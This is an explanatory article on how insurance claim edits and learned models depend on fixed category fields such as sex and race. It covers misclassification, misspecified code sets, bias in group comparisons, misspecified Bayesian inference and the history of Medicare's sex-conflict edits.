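# How automated decision systems inherit the rigid categories of administrative data

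## What a category field is and how automated systems use it

Administrative data are the records that organisations keep to run their own affairs, such as tax files, benefit rolls, hospital registrations and insurance claims. An automated decision system is a computer program that uses these records to make a decision about a person, such as whether to pay a medical bill or grant a benefit. Some of these programs apply rules that people wrote, while others apply a statistical model fitted to past cases. Both kinds take much of their information from fields with a short list of permitted answers, such as sex, race or citizenship status, and usually treat the answer as true. This causes problems when the answer is wrong or out of date, or when no permitted answer fits the person, because the program often has nothing else to check the answer against.

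### The parts of a record

A database stores facts in fields, much as a paper form has boxes. A category field accepts only values from a fixed list. The list and the definitions of its values make up the field's code set. eCFR's *Title 45*, the online text of US federal health regulations, also defines a code set as including both the codes and their "descriptors", the text that defines each code.

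A standard can list the codes for a field without defining them. According to the *Standards History* of HL7, an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health records, an early version of its messaging standard listed F, M, O and U for a field called "Sex" but defined none of them. A later version renamed the field "Administrative Sex" but still described it as containing the patient's sex.

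The schema is the design of the whole database or form: its fields, their permitted values and which fields are compulsory. On the standard US claim form for doctors' services, Noridian's *Claim Form Instructions* require either M or F for the patient's sex. Noridian processes claims for Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled people. It rejects a form as unprocessable if both boxes are marked or neither is. Nevada Medicaid lets doctors fill in the same field but does not use the answer to decide the claim. The form has a separate field for the sex of the insured person, who may not be the patient. Sharp Health Plan's *CMS 1500 claim form guide* tells doctors to leave that field blank if they do not know the answer.

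The running example is an invented insurance claim. A clinic performed a cervical screening test on a 42-year-old patient who has a cervix, then billed an insurer.

| Field | Value in the record | What the schema permits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 14 March 1984 | One date, compulsory |
| Sex | M | M or F, compulsory |
| Procedure | Cervical screening | A code from the procedure list, compulsory |
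| Organs present | – | No such field |

### How a rule reads the record

In insurance, an edit is an automated check that rejects, returns or flags a claim with invalid or conflicting fields. GAO's *Medicare* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes edits as controls that run on every Medicare claim before payment and deny those that break a requirement. An older GAO report also describes edits that flag claims for further review.

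Claims go through these checks in stages, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The first checks confirm that the claim is complete and its basic details are valid. Later checks look for duplicates and then compare the claim with coverage and payment policy. That last stage includes more than 4.5 million edits on procedure codes, including quantity limits that would stop a claim for trimming 13 toenails.

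The invented claim passes the first stage easily, since the box is full and M is a permitted value. It duplicates nothing. Then the insurer's program applies a rule of a kind that Medicare has also used:

`if sex = M and procedure is on the female-only list, then reject`

The program only compares two codes, so applying the rule to a patient's body relies on the assumptions that M in this field means the patient has no cervix and that whoever entered the M did so correctly. If both assumptions are true, the claim must contain a mistake, perhaps a mistyped procedure code or somebody else's insurance number. For this patient, at least one assumption is false, and the record doesn't show which.

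The harm depends on what the program does next. HL7's *Gender can't drive clinical processes if it's administrative*, a request to amend one of its standards, quotes guidance on this kind of rule. According to the guidance, software would ideally test the specific feature that matters, such as anatomy. Hospitals seldom record such observations, so using administrative gender instead is "common practice". The guidance therefore recommends that an alert about a hysterectomy on a male be a warning or an error that staff can override.

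A clinic can override an edit by adding an override code to the claim, which states that an apparent conflict is not an error. Duplicate checks already use similar codes. In MedPAC's example, the codes RT and LT show that two identical procedures on one day were done on the right and left sides. The system can also abstain, passing the case to a person or a further check instead of deciding automatically, as Medicare's contractors do with suspected duplicates. Delay can also cost money, because Medicare must pay a "clean" claim within 30 days or owe interest, but a claim that needs further investigation is by definition not clean.

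### How a learned model reads it

A learned model contains no such line of code. Its builders take a table of past claims, turn each category into numbers (M might become 1 and F 0), and label each row with the outcome they want the model to predict, which here is whether the insurer paid or refused. Training then adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions disagree with the labels as little as possible. The measure of that disagreement, including any extra penalty the builders give to one kind of error, is the model's objective. The labels are its ground truth, meaning the data that count as correct and that everything else is checked against.

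Suppose the insurer's files hold 1,000 past claims with an M and a screening code. The insurer refused 990 of them under the old rule, although 600 of the 1,000 patients had a cervix and a valid claim. A model that refuses all 1,000 claims matches its labels 99 per cent of the time but makes the correct decision for only 40 per cent of the patients. Testing the model against the same labels cannot reveal this gap.

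Other columns could help in principle, because a model can learn patterns that nobody wrote into a rule. An earlier claim for childbirth, for example, is good evidence that a patient has a cervix. But if the insurer refused those patients too, using the childbirth column doesn't bring the predictions any closer to the labels, so training gives the column no weight.

Recruitment software has the same difficulty. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that evaluations of résumé-screening tools typically compare the tool with human ratings or earlier hiring decisions, either of which may carry old biases. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses causal diagrams to show how error in the label interacts with other faults, including unrecorded factors, selection in which cases enter the data, and the effects of earlier decisions on later outcomes. The insurer's files would have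 all of these faults. For example, a patient who expects a refusal may skip the test, leaving no claim or result to show that the refusal would have been a mistake.

### Four ways a record can fail

The simplest failure is a wrong value. A clerk registers a woman and types M.

A stale value was once correct but has not been updated. The patient may have registered as a man some years ago, then returned to living as a woman and changed her documents, while the insurer still has M on file. Citizenship fields also go stale when an immigrant naturalises.

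Sometimes a field has no right value for a person. A patient whose legal sex is neither male nor female cannot correctly fill in a required field that accepts only M or F. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) describe an ideal classification system as one that sorts by consistent principles, has mutually exclusive categories, and covers everything in its domain. None of the working systems they examined met these conditions, and they doubted that any could. Designers usually fill the gaps with a leftover category such as "none of the above". In *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) finds leftover categories almost anywhere people have to choose between categories.

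Finally, a field's value may be correct but not provide the information the decision depends on. The patient may be a transgender man whose administrative sex is M on every document he owns. That value is correct, but it doesn't show whether he has a cervix. Health records are prone to this failure because one field is used for so many purposes. HL7 calls its own patient-gender field "semantically vague" and notes that systems use it both to choose reference ranges for laboratory tests and to match patients with their insurance. The insurer and the hospital may even record different sexes for the same person, each correct for its own purpose.

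Race shows the problem more clearly, because a race field can contain several different things. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) distinguishes between self-identification, where people choose their own category, ascription, where an observer assigns one, and inference, where software guesses it from other data. Self-identification probably gives the most accurate labels but leaves the most gaps. Ascription leaves fewer gaps but is much less accurate, while inference is the easiest to scale and adds its own biases.

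Whether to use self-identified or perceived race depends on the question being asked, not just on which value is more accurate. An auditor who wants to know whether landlords turn away applicants who look Black to them needs to know how the landlords saw the applicants. Self-identified race, even if recorded perfectly, measures something else. The same choice arises for a clinical formula that takes race as an input.

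Social scientists discuss this as construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) treats construct validity as always a matter of degree. This fits the sex field, where M is decent evidence about anatomy across a whole population but poor evidence about a transgender man's anatomy.

### Misclassification and categorical misspecification

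Wrong and stale values are both misclassifications, meaning that the code set includes a correct value for the case but the record has a different one. In categorical misspecification, no permitted value describes the case, or the field does not measure what the decision depends on.

A record is misclassified if one of the permitted values, as defined, is true of the person but the record holds a different one. The category is misspecified if no permitted value is true of the person, or if even the correct value would lack information needed for the decision. A record can have both problems at once. More careful data entry fixes misclassification but not misspecification.

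In the screening claim, if a clerk entered M for a woman by mistake, changing it to F corrects the record and the claim goes through. If the patient is a transgender man and the field means administrative gender, M is already correct, but the category is misspecified for this decision. Changing it to F would get the bill paid but create a misclassification, which might cause problems wherever else the hospital uses the field. The two claims look identical to the insurer. If the field has no definition, as in HL7's early standard, the test can't be applied until somebody defines the field.

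In a sample record from HL7 Australia's *AU Base Implementation Guide*, a patient transitioned from male to female in 2001, but an entry that the record-keeper acquired in 2005 gives "male" with no end date. The entry is correct because it records biological sex at birth, and its source, a scanned Queensland birth certificate, still lists male. HL7 Australia's *AU Core Implementation Guide* defines sex assigned at birth as information that is captured once and not expected to change, although a person's sex can. If a program copies that "male" into a field for the patient's current administrative sex, the value is immediately out of date, even though nobody has changed it.

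The third case concerns a non-binary patient and a longer code set. HL7 now permits male, female, other and unknown. "Unknown" means that a proper value applies but nobody knows it, so it would misclassify a patient who has stated their gender. "Other" is correct by its definition, but it does not show whether the patient has a cervix, so the category remains misspecified for screening. The fault now lies in the fit between the field and the decision rather than in the code set. Whether the claim is rejected then depends on how the insurer's rule happens to be worded. The current rule rejects only M and so accepts "other", whereas a rule that rejected everyone except F would refuse the same patient.

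### Why institutions fix their categories

Fixed categories can fail in all these ways, but there is still a strong case for using them instead of free text, starting with comparability. MedPAC explains that all US insurers use the same basic claims format, under a process that Congress set up in 1996, so a clinic can bill any of them without learning a new format. Comparison can also make people's work visible. Bowker and Star followed a group of nursing researchers in Iowa who built a list of 336 standard nursing tasks because hospital records had included nurses' work in the price of the room.

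Speed matters because these systems handle so many cases. Medicare's contractors processed more than 1.1 billion claims in fiscal year 2023, about three million a day. Manual review generally covers less than 1 per cent of claims, according to GAO. A program can check the rest only if their contents are in a form it can compare.

Fraud control is a limited argument for standard codes, because automated denials account for little of the fraud that Medicare estimates it prevents. *Crushing Fraud*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reports that automated edits refused nearly 1.2 million items or services in 2025, worth over $200 million. CMS estimates that it prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, of which GAO attributes $132 million, about 1 per cent, to automated denials before payment. Most of the $11.9 billion came from expelling or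 suspending providers, and many improper claims are found only when somebody reads the medical record. Standard codes still matter for catching large schemes, because investigators find them by looking for odd patterns, such as a sudden spike in one provider's billing, which are easy to count only when everyone codes alike.

The strongest argument for classification is equal treatment. An official who must apply one rule to one set of values has less room for favouritism. In the tuberculosis sanatoriums that Bowker and Star describe, release depended partly on how well a patient negotiated with the doctors, who thought middle-class patients more reliable. Discrimination is also hard to prove without categories. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that many US states and localities left race out of their early COVID-19 data, which hid how badly the disease was hitting Black, Indigenous and Latino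 communities. When the federal government decided in 1997 to let people choose more than one race, many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the change, fearing the loss of distinctions that policy relied on.

Designers also cannot solve the problem by endlessly adding values. A 1927 manual of joint causes of death listed some 8,300 terms, and Bowker and Star report that a complete guide to their combinations would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Doctors do what is feasible when they complete a death certificate, and studies repeatedly find that they have favourite categories. If the family will see the certificate, a doctor may record syphilis as heart failure.

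The central point of Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* is that a classification changes the cases it sorts. Its harshest example is South Africa under apartheid, where the state's racial category determined where a person could live, work and study. Over 100,000 people formally appealed their classification, and officials rejected most of the appeals. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the strain on a person whose life does not fit a category. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) treats the choice of who belongs in which category as a governance decision that the process of measurement usually hides. It also draws attention to the feedback between measuring a category and enforcing it.

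The clinic in the invented case can start such a loop by changing the M to an F. The insurer then pays, and its files contain one more screening test under F and none under M. The next person to review the female-only list therefore finds no reason to change it.

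## What a wrong or ill-fitting category does to a decision, in theory

Suppose clinics stop changing M to F before they submit claims. Simple arithmetic then gives the share of the insurer's refusals that will be wrong, and this share rises as the data get cleaner. Wrong values in a category field also distort comparisons between groups, often by making the groups look more alike. A program that has to choose between two ill-fitting values can assign one of them a probability close to 1. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

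### Edits and base rates

An insurer receives a million claims for procedures on its female-only list. In 400 of them, a billing error has put an M beside the procedure. Another 600 carry an M and contain no error, because the patient's administrative sex is male and the patient has the organ concerned. The other 999,000 claims carry an F and are valid. The edit rejects all 1,000 claims with an M, and 60 per cent of those rejections are wrong.

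Better data entry then cuts the 400 errors to 100. The edit now rejects 700 claims, including the same 600 valid ones, so the share of rejections that are wrong rises to 86 per cent.

| Billing errors with an M | Valid claims with an M | Claims rejected | Wrong share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 100 | 600 | 700 | 86% |
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 100% |

In general, if *e* claims carry an M by error and *v* carry it correctly, the wrong share is *v* / (*v* + *e*), assuming that clinics cannot override the edit and that better data entry leaves *v* unchanged. The second assumption is reasonable here because the 600 records contain no mistake for a clerk to correct.

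The insurer could still defend its edit by accurately stating that the edit rejects only 600 of 999,600 valid claims, or 0.06 per cent. The two percentages have different denominators. Almost all valid claims carry an F, so the rule does not affect them, but it rejects every valid claim with an M. A more useful measure is the number of valid claims refused for each error caught, which is 1.5 at first and six after data entry improves. Whether that is acceptable depends on how heavily the objective weights each kind of mistake.

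Software that predicts race from surnames can go wrong for a similar reason. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) describes a list of typically Asian surnames that includes Lee. A program that scores names by their resemblance to the list gives Lee a high Asian score, yet most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. The score doesn't reflect how few Florida voters are Asian.

### How misclassification mixes two groups

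Auditors also use category fields to compare groups, for example to check whether an insurer refuses members of group A more often than members of group B. A confusion matrix is a table that compares people's true categories with their recorded ones.

| | Record holds A | Record holds B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly A | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Truly B | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

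The errors are equal in number, but they affect the smaller group more. Clerks have misfiled only one B in twenty, but those 400 people make up a fifth of everyone recorded as A.

Suppose the insurer's true refusal rates are 20 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. The auditor can see only the recorded groups, each of which mixes true members of A and B. The refusal rate is 0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 10 = 18 per cent for recorded group A and 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5 per cent for recorded group B. The auditor therefore measures a gap of 7.5 percentage points, when the true gap is 10.

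The general formula takes two lines of algebra. Write *a* and *b* for the true rates, α for the share of recorded A who are truly B, and β for the share of recorded B who are truly A:

`recorded rate of A = (1 − α)a + αb`

`recorded rate of B = βa + (1 − β)b`

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

`recorded gap = (1 − α − β)(a − b)`

In the example, α is 0.20 and β is 0.05, so the auditor sees 75 per cent of the true gap. If α and β add up to 1, both recorded groups contain the same mixture and the measured gap is zero, whatever the size of the true gap.

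*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) uses this relationship to correct fairness tests. If a regulator tolerates a true gap of at most 4 points, the auditor in the example should allow a recorded gap of only 3. An insurer with a recorded gap of 3.5 points would pass the uncorrected test but fail the corrected one.

The derivation assumes that, within each true group, people with a wrong record have the same refusal rate as people with a correct one. Epidemiologists call such errors non-differential. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that they usually pull an estimated effect towards zero, with some exceptions. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives two. One arises when errors in the category and the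 outcome depend on each other, for instance because both come from the same questionnaire. The other arises when there are more than two categories, because mixing between them can push some comparisons away from zero.

Errors that are correlated with the outcome can also inflate the measured gap between groups. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, construct a town with a rich and a poor neighbourhood. The rich one has 70 residents of race *a* and 30 of race *b*, and the poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70 per cent of *a* and 30 per cent of *b*, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race labels each person with the majority race of their neighbourhood. The labelled groups have approval rates of 100 and 0 per cent, a gap of 100 points. In a second example,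 the lender favours *b* over *a* at every income level, and the same labelling turns an overall gap of 10 points into 46.

This result differs from that of Chasalow and colleagues, who prove that assigning everyone to their most likely race shrinks a gap. Their proof concerns people within one area, and it assumes that names have no further connection with the outcome once race and area are known. Chen and colleagues pool two areas with very different approval rates, and with their labels, the comparison between races also includes the difference between neighbourhoods. An auditor therefore needs to know how the errors arose before concluding that a recorded gap understates the true one.

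In real data, classification errors can be much more common for some groups than for others. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* (Reid, Obure and colleagues, 2023) compared hospital records with birth certificates for about 727,000 births in Florida. Birth certificates typically carry the mother's own account of her race. The two sources agreed for roughly nine in ten white and Black mothers, but for only 28 per cent of American Indian and Alaska Native mothers. Hospitals listed slightly more of these mothers as Asian or Pacific Islander than as American Indian or Alaska Native. Three in four of the mothers whom hospitals listed as American Indian or Alaska Native were not in that group according to their birth certificates.

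For most groups, these errors hardly changed the statewide rate of life-threatening complications. For American Indian and Alaska Native mothers, hospital data gave a rate 79 per cent higher than the certificates did. Under the mixing formula, a gap this large is possible only if the wrongly included mothers had about twice the group's true rate. If they did not, the errors must have been correlated with complications, or chance must have had a large effect because the group was small.

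### When the bias can be undone

An auditor who knows α and β can recover the true gap of 10 points by dividing the recorded gap of 7.5 by 0.75. An auditor who doesn't know them can't tell whether the true gap is 7.5 with no errors, 10 with α + β at 0.25, or 15 with α + β at 0.5. Collecting more records of the same kind does not help, because all three explanations predict the same data. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states the general result for machine learning that the true pattern is recoverable if the matrix of error rates is known, but that estimating both from noisy labels requires a further assumption.

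The most direct remedy is to check a sample of records against a better source, as Reid and colleagues did. The sample has to come from the place where the auditor will apply the results. The median hospital in their study correctly recorded 74 per cent of Hispanic mothers, but the middle half of hospitals ranged from 58 to 86 per cent, so a statewide matrix could badly mislead an auditor at any one hospital.

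Checking only one of the values is not enough either. If an insurer phones every patient recorded as M and corrects the mistakes, the wrong Fs remain. In *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation*, Denteh and Nguimkeu (2025) study yes-or-no survey answers where researchers can verify only one of the two. They find that simply using the corrected answers does not remove or even reduce the bias, but a model that accounts for the remaining errors can.

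Several error-prone records can substitute for one good one if their errors are independent. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that, under its assumptions, three such labels per person are enough to recover the matrix of error rates and two are not. If an insurer and a tax office copied a person's sex from a hospital's record, the three records count as only one label. Another approach, which *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) reviews, relies on anchor points, which are cases whose true category is practically certain. The auditor measures how often the record is wrong in these cases and assumes the same error rate elsewhere.

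All these methods assume that each person has a true category in the code set. Reid and colleagues had to leave out 13,743 mothers who reported several races, because the hospital record has no value for them. McAdam, Richard and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System*, had the same problem with a US military database that allows only one race per person. Of the serving and retired personnel who described themselves as both white and Black, the database listed 41 per cent as Black, 32 per cent as "other" and 15 per cent as white. The accuracy figures exclude everyone who reported several races. A field can therefore have a high measured accuracy even when its codes cannot describe some of the people it covers.

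### Berk's theorem

Programs that infer a category from other data also need a code set that fits. A Bayesian program gives each hypothesis a probability, called its prior, then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted each new piece of data. The updated probability is called the posterior. If one of the hypotheses is true and the data can distinguish it from the rest, the posterior normally settles on it. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens when all the hypotheses are false.

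The posterior still narrows, and it settles on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This divergence is the average, over the observations that actually occur, of the logarithm of each observation's true probability divided by the probability the hypothesis gives it. A perfect hypothesis has a divergence of zero. Each observation adds a term to the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses, and in the long run the average term equals the difference between their divergences. The odds in favor of the better one therefore grow exponentially with the amount of data, even if both fit poorly.

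Now let a program choose between F and M for a patient whose sex field is blank, with equal priors. It has 100 indicators, such as a form of address or an old prescription. The program assumes that each indicator points to F with probability 3/4 if the patient is F and 1/4 if the patient is M. An indicator for F thus multiplies the odds on F by 3, and an indicator for M divides them by 3. For this patient, 55 indicators point to F and 45 to M:

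`odds of F to M = 3^55 / 3^45 = 3^10 = 59,049 to 1`

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that in this kind of two-way choice, only the counts matter when the signals are independent given the truth. A patient with ten indicators for F and none for M would get the same odds as this one.

Yet neither value fits. Out of a hundred indicators, a patient who matched the program's idea of F should have about 75 for F, and one who matched its idea of M about 25. The true rate is 55 per cent, and the divergence from it is 0.094 for F and 0.204 for M. F fits less badly, and over a hundred indicators this modest advantage makes the program nearly certain of F.

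The lead of ten indicators may be due to chance. If a patient's indicators are equally likely to point either way, chance alone gives one value or the other a lead of ten or more in 37 per cent of cases. Those patients would then receive odds of at least 59,000 to 1 for a value that fits them no better than the other.

More data would not settle the matter for these patients. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describe Berk's example of a fair coin when the only hypotheses are that the chance of heads is 25 or 75 per cent. As the tosses accumulate, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty of one hypothesis and near-certainty of the other. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which proposes Bayesian safeguards for AI systems, uses a similar example to show that its convergence result requires the true hypothesis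 to be among those considered.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated how quickly Bayesian support becomes extreme when both hypotheses are wrong. They tested a fair coin against hypotheses of 40 and 60 per cent heads. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior probability of each hypothesis lay between 1 and 99 per cent in only 27 per cent of data sets, and after a million tosses in fewer than 1 per cent. When one hypothesis was slightly less wrong (42 per cent against 60), the worse one received over 99 per cent support in about 15 per cent of data sets of 1,000 tosses. Yang and Zhu suspect that this explains why Bayesian programs often give nearly 100 per cent support to evolutionary trees that contradict each other, a long-standing puzzle in biology.

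The version of Berk's result that Esponda and Pouzo prove assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no hypothesis has a zero prior, and that no observation is vastly more probable under one hypothesis than in reality. A choice between two values easily meets most of these conditions, but its observations may not be independent. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result, within limits, to much richer sets of hypotheses. Even so, the posterior does not always settle on the least bad hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found simple regression problems in which the posterior moved to ever more complicated and worse hypotheses as data accumulated, although a good one was available.

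Few administrative systems are Bayesian, but the result also applies to the many learned models trained on log loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to what happened. Grünwald and van Ommen show that the hypothesis with the lowest expected log loss also has the lowest divergence. With ample data, a model trained this way therefore tends towards the same least bad answer, and nothing in the training would show its builders that all the available answers were poor.

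### Detecting a misfit

The posterior compares the hypotheses only with one another. A predictive check tests whether the most probable hypothesis fits the data, by calculating how often it would produce data at least as unusual as those observed. If the patient really matched the program's model of F, 55 or fewer indicators for F would turn up about once in 90,000 cases, yet the program gives F a probability of 99.998 per cent. In one of Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, a check of this kind flagged an event to which the model had given a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

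The false certainty arose because the code set lacked a hypothesis, so another option is to add it. A third value, under which indicators point either way with equal probability, makes the 55–45 split about 7,300 times more probable than F does. Even with a prior probability of one in a thousand, it would end up more than 14 times as probable as F.

Both methods need plenty of evidence about each person. With four indicators, 21 per cent of patients who fit F perfectly will have an even split, so an even split doesn't show that a patient fits badly. A check across thousands of records might find more even splits than expected, but it could not identify which patients don't fit.

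Predictive checks also don't detect when a field measures the wrong thing. In the screening example, if 76 of 100 indicators point to M for the transgender man, the hypothesis M predicts them very well, so the check passes whether or not he has a cervix.

The main objection to the worked example is that real systems rarely have anything like 100 independent indicators. The standard US method for inferring race uses two, surname and address. Two indicators of the strength in the example give odds of at most 9 to 1, so a careful program's result should still carry some uncertainty. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) notes that Berk's early results covered only independent data, and examines what happens when observations depend on one another in complicated ways.

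The objection is right about the evidence, but a program can still count dependent indicators as if they were independent. Suppose a hundred entries in a patient's file are ten copies each of ten original facts, and six of the facts point to F and four to M, each by 3 to 1. The real odds are 3², or 9 to 1. A program that treats every copy as new evidence counts 60 entries for F and 40 for M, and computes odds of 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion to 1. This mistake is easy to make with administrative records, because agencies fill in their fields from each other's files. The screening edit goes further and treats a single field as conclusive.

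### What theory cannot supply

None of these results measures how often a category fails in practice. The 60 per cent share of wrong rejections came from an invented figure of 600 valid claims among the thousand with an M. If there had been 10 valid claims and 990 errors, the same formula would have given 1 per cent. The insurer's totals can't show which split is closer to the truth, so someone has to check the refused claims to find out which patients had the organ.

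## Medicare's sex-conflict checks: what the rule documents show

Medicare used to have a rule like the one that rejects the invented screening claim. In 2009 CMS acknowledged that its checks were stopping some valid claims. It kept the checks but gave hospitals and doctors codes to override them. CMS began switching the checks off in 2024, but at least two private insurers still required the codes in mid-2025.

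### How the Medicare Code Editor worked

Medicare pays hospitals for each inpatient stay at a rate that depends on the stay's payment group. A program called Grouper assigns the group based on the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures and destination on leaving hospital. According to CMS's *Updates to the Publication 100-04 Claims Processing Manual* (2024), Grouper does not check whether this information is accurate. Another program, the Medicare Code Editor, therefore examines the claim for "incorrect billing data". This precaution is reasonable because a mistyped procedure could put the stay in the wrong group.

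The Code Editor needs the patient's age, sex, discharge status and discharge date, with up to 25 diagnoses and 25 procedures. The claim gives the patient's sex as M, F or U, which becomes 1 for male, 2 for female or 0 for unknown. Any other value triggers an "invalid sex" edit, which tests only whether the value is on the permitted list.

The sex-conflict edit compared a permitted sex value with the diagnoses and procedures on the claim. It used four lists, which covered female-only diagnoses, female-only procedures, male-only diagnoses and male-only procedures. These lists fill 146 pages of the program's reference manual, *Definitions of Medicare Code Edits* (2022). The female-only diagnoses take up 58 of those pages, many with pregnancy codes, and the male-only diagnoses take up 10. A patient recorded as male could therefore trigger the edit with far more diagnoses than a patient recorded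 as female, although the length of a list doesn't show how many claims it stopped.

The manual's examples of a conflict are a male patient with cervical cancer and a female patient who has her prostate removed. In both cases, according to the manual, "either the patient's diagnosis, procedure or sex is presumed to be incorrect". For a transgender man with cervical cancer and an M on his record, all three may be correct. The rule treated every conflict as a misclassification and made no provision for categorical misspecification.

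Medicare's contractors returned a conflicting claim to the hospital and counted it as improperly completed. For the similar edits that remain, CMS requires the hospital to review the patient's record, enter the correct information and resubmit the claim. A hospital that reviewed this man's record would have found nothing to correct, and could have passed the check only by entering something false, such as an F for his sex or a different diagnosis.

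### Two override codes

CMS first issued instructions about these claims in October 2009 and replaced them in December. The December version, *Instructions Regarding Processing Claims Rejecting for Gender/Procedure Conflict* (2009), covers transgender and intersex patients, though it uses some older terms for them. Two other programs were rejecting their claims: the Integrated Outpatient Code Editor, which checks hospital outpatient claims, and the Common Working File, a central system that checks claims before payment. CMS called the results "inappropriate denials" and introduced two override codes, effective 1 April 2010.

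Hospitals and other institutions were to use condition code 45, then named "Ambiguous Gender Category", which applies to the whole claim. When a hospital added the code to an outpatient claim, Medicare's claims system passed a flag to the outpatient editor, which skipped its sex edits. The Common Working File also overrode its sex edits when it found the code. CMS gave its contractors no extra money to make these changes.

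Doctors and other clinicians were to use KX, a modifier they attach to a single procedure code. KX already had the official meaning "Requirements specified in the medical policy have been met". CMS made it a multipurpose modifier so that clinicians could also use it on a sex-specific procedure to tell the contractor that the apparent conflict was not an error.

Code 45 turns off the sex edits for the whole claim, so it can let through errors that KX would not. Suppose a transgender woman with an F on her record has a prostate biopsy, and a clerk mistypes another item on the claim as a testicular operation. Code 45 lets both items through, whereas KX clears only the biopsy. KX also reveals less about the patient, because it has several uses and does not by itself identify anyone as transgender, while code 45 was defined as meaning that the patient had "ambiguous gender characteristics".

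The old name also poorly described a transgender man whose gender is not ambiguous to him or his doctor. DecisionHealth, which publishes billing news for medical practices, reported that the National Uniform Billing Committee, the body that maintains the code, was changing the name to "Gender Incongruence". Hospitals were to keep using the code as before.

CMS's October 2009 instructions had also covered the Medicare Code Editor (MCE). CMS dropped it from the December version because "MCE can't make the required changes", but did not explain why. The December policy statement limited code 45 to outpatient claims, yet in the new manual text CMS told institutions to put the code on "any inpatient or outpatient claim" for these patients. A hospital that followed the manual for an inpatient in May 2010 would have added a code that the Code Editor could not act on.

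CMS had a workaround for inpatient claims by October 2010. Its *Instructions Regarding the Processing of Inpatient Claims for Gender/Procedure Conflict* (2010) changed the claims system but not the Code Editor. The Code Editor still reported a sex conflict, but the claims system ignored the report if the hospital had added code 45 and the claim had failed no other kind of edit. A claim that also had an invalid discharge status would still go back, presumably until the hospital had corrected that status.

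Neither instruction gives the number of affected claims. CMS described "an increasing number" of denials in 2009 and "rare cases" in 2010. Both descriptions could be accurate, but neither shows what share of the stopped claims were valid, which is needed to calculate how many rejections were wrong.

### How the checks ended

The outpatient checks ended first. CMS's *April 2024 Integrated Outpatient Code Editor (I/OCE) Specifications Version 25.1* (2024) discontinued two edits from 1 April 2024, one for conflicts between sex and diagnosis and one for conflicts between sex and procedure. CMS also published the codes it was removing from the female-only and male-only lists. These included a procedure code for prostate cancer screening and the diagnosis code for cervical cancer screening, the service in the running example.

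The lists had also covered surgery to change a patient's sex, with the male-to-female operation on the male-only list and the female-to-male operation on the female-only list. A woman would therefore have triggered the edit if she had changed her record to F before the operation, but not if she had waited until afterwards.

CMS ended the inpatient edit on 1 October 2024, although it did not publish the revised manual text until 14 November. It told contractors to stop applying the edit "for any dates of service". The Code Editor keeps its old versions and selects one by the patient's discharge date. When CMS ended a check on open biopsies in 2010, it left that check in force for claims that use the older versions. It made no such exception for the sex-conflict edit, so the edit should not apply even to late claims for earlier stays. The outpatient change has no effective date before 1 April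 2024, so the old check apparently still applied to services in March 2024.

In the same update, CMS deleted the manual's instructions on code 45 and KX and inactivated a coding rule headed "Designation of Sex". It described the deleted instructions as obsolete and specific to Medicare, and noted that the National Uniform Billing Committee maintains the national instructions for these codes. It did not explain why it switched off the edit. For doctors' claims, CMS removed the override instructions but did not separately state that the Common Working File had stopped its own sex checks.

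| Type of claim | Where the check ran | Override and start date | End of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital outpatient | Outpatient editor and Common Working File | Code 45, 1 April 2010 | 1 April 2024 in the outpatient editor |
| Hospital inpatient | Medicare Code Editor | Code 45, 1 October 2010 | 1 October 2024 |
| Doctors and other clinicians | Contractors' systems and Common Working File | KX, 1 April 2010 | No separate date; override instructions deleted from 1 October 2024 |

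Hospitals must still report one of the three values in the sex field, because Grouper may need it to choose a payment group. Medicare no longer uses the field to judge whether the diagnoses and procedures are plausible.

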